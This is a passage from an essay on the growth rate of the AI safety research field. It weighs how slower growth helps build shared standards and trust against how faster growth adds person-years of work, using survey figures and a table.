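The second column assumes that newcomers and experienced people are equally likely to leave. About 60% of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 had been involved for less than two years, which is close to the 59% in the table. The match may be partly luck, because the survey wasn't a random sample. Many newcomers to AI safety are experienced in other work.

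### The case for slower growth

Researchers need time to agree on what counts as good evidence. For example, the researchers who rated experiments for Anthropic's TASTE benchmark agreed more after discussing their scores. Such discussions are easier when most participants have had them before. When half the field is new, researchers may keep repeating old arguments or split into groups that each learn one mentor's standards.

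Trust based on personal knowledge also weakens as the field grows. Suppose a researcher can know 150 colleagues well enough to judge their work. That is 38% of a field of 400 people, McAleese's estimate for 2022, and 14% of a field of 1,100. After three more years of 40% annual growth, it would be 5%. Employers who rely on recommendations would then know less about most applicants. A field of that size needs more formal ways to judge work, such as common evaluation forms or respected journals, which take years to establish.

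Fast growth might also lower the quality of research, but there is little evidence for this. Applicants to MATS seem to have become better qualified as their numbers grew, but nobody has compared the quality of safety research before and after the boom.

### The case for faster growth

Supporters of faster growth argue that the field is far too small for its task and may not have long to complete it. They can accept that new researchers are less productive on average and still want more of them. The drop in productivity they should accept depends on how much time the field has.

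If a field of 1,100 people grows by 40% a year rather than 21%, its year-end sizes over five years add up to 67% more person-years of work. The faster-growing field produces more in total unless fast growth lowers the average person's output by more than 40%.

| Period | Extra years of work from 40% growth instead of 21% | Fall in average output that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 27% |
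| 5 years | 67% | 40% |
| 10 years | 196% | 66% |

Having little time is a weaker reason to grow the field quickly than it first appears. Faster growth would help much less if dangerous AI were three years away than if it were ten, because most of the extra people would arrive late. If training them took up much of senior researchers' time, the research lost early on could cancel the gain. But the shared standards and trust that slower growth allows also take years to become useful, so if time is very short, neither policy matters as much as what the present researchers choose to do.

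The calculation also leaves out differences in the value of the work and in the backgrounds of newcomers. Ten people who independently check a company's safety claims may be more useful than ten who run slight variations of one experiment. If the additional people are experienced engineers, professors and lawyers, they put less strain on supervisors and may bring useful standards from other professions.

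Machine learning grew at a similar speed, with attendance at NeurIPS rising by about 35% a year between 2016 and 2019, and the technology advanced a great deal in the years that followed. But ML researchers could compare methods by running them on the same test data, even if they had never met and disagreed about where the technology was going. AI safety researchers often have no agreed test of whether a method would work on a system more capable than any that exists, so they have to rely more on argument and on each other's judgement.
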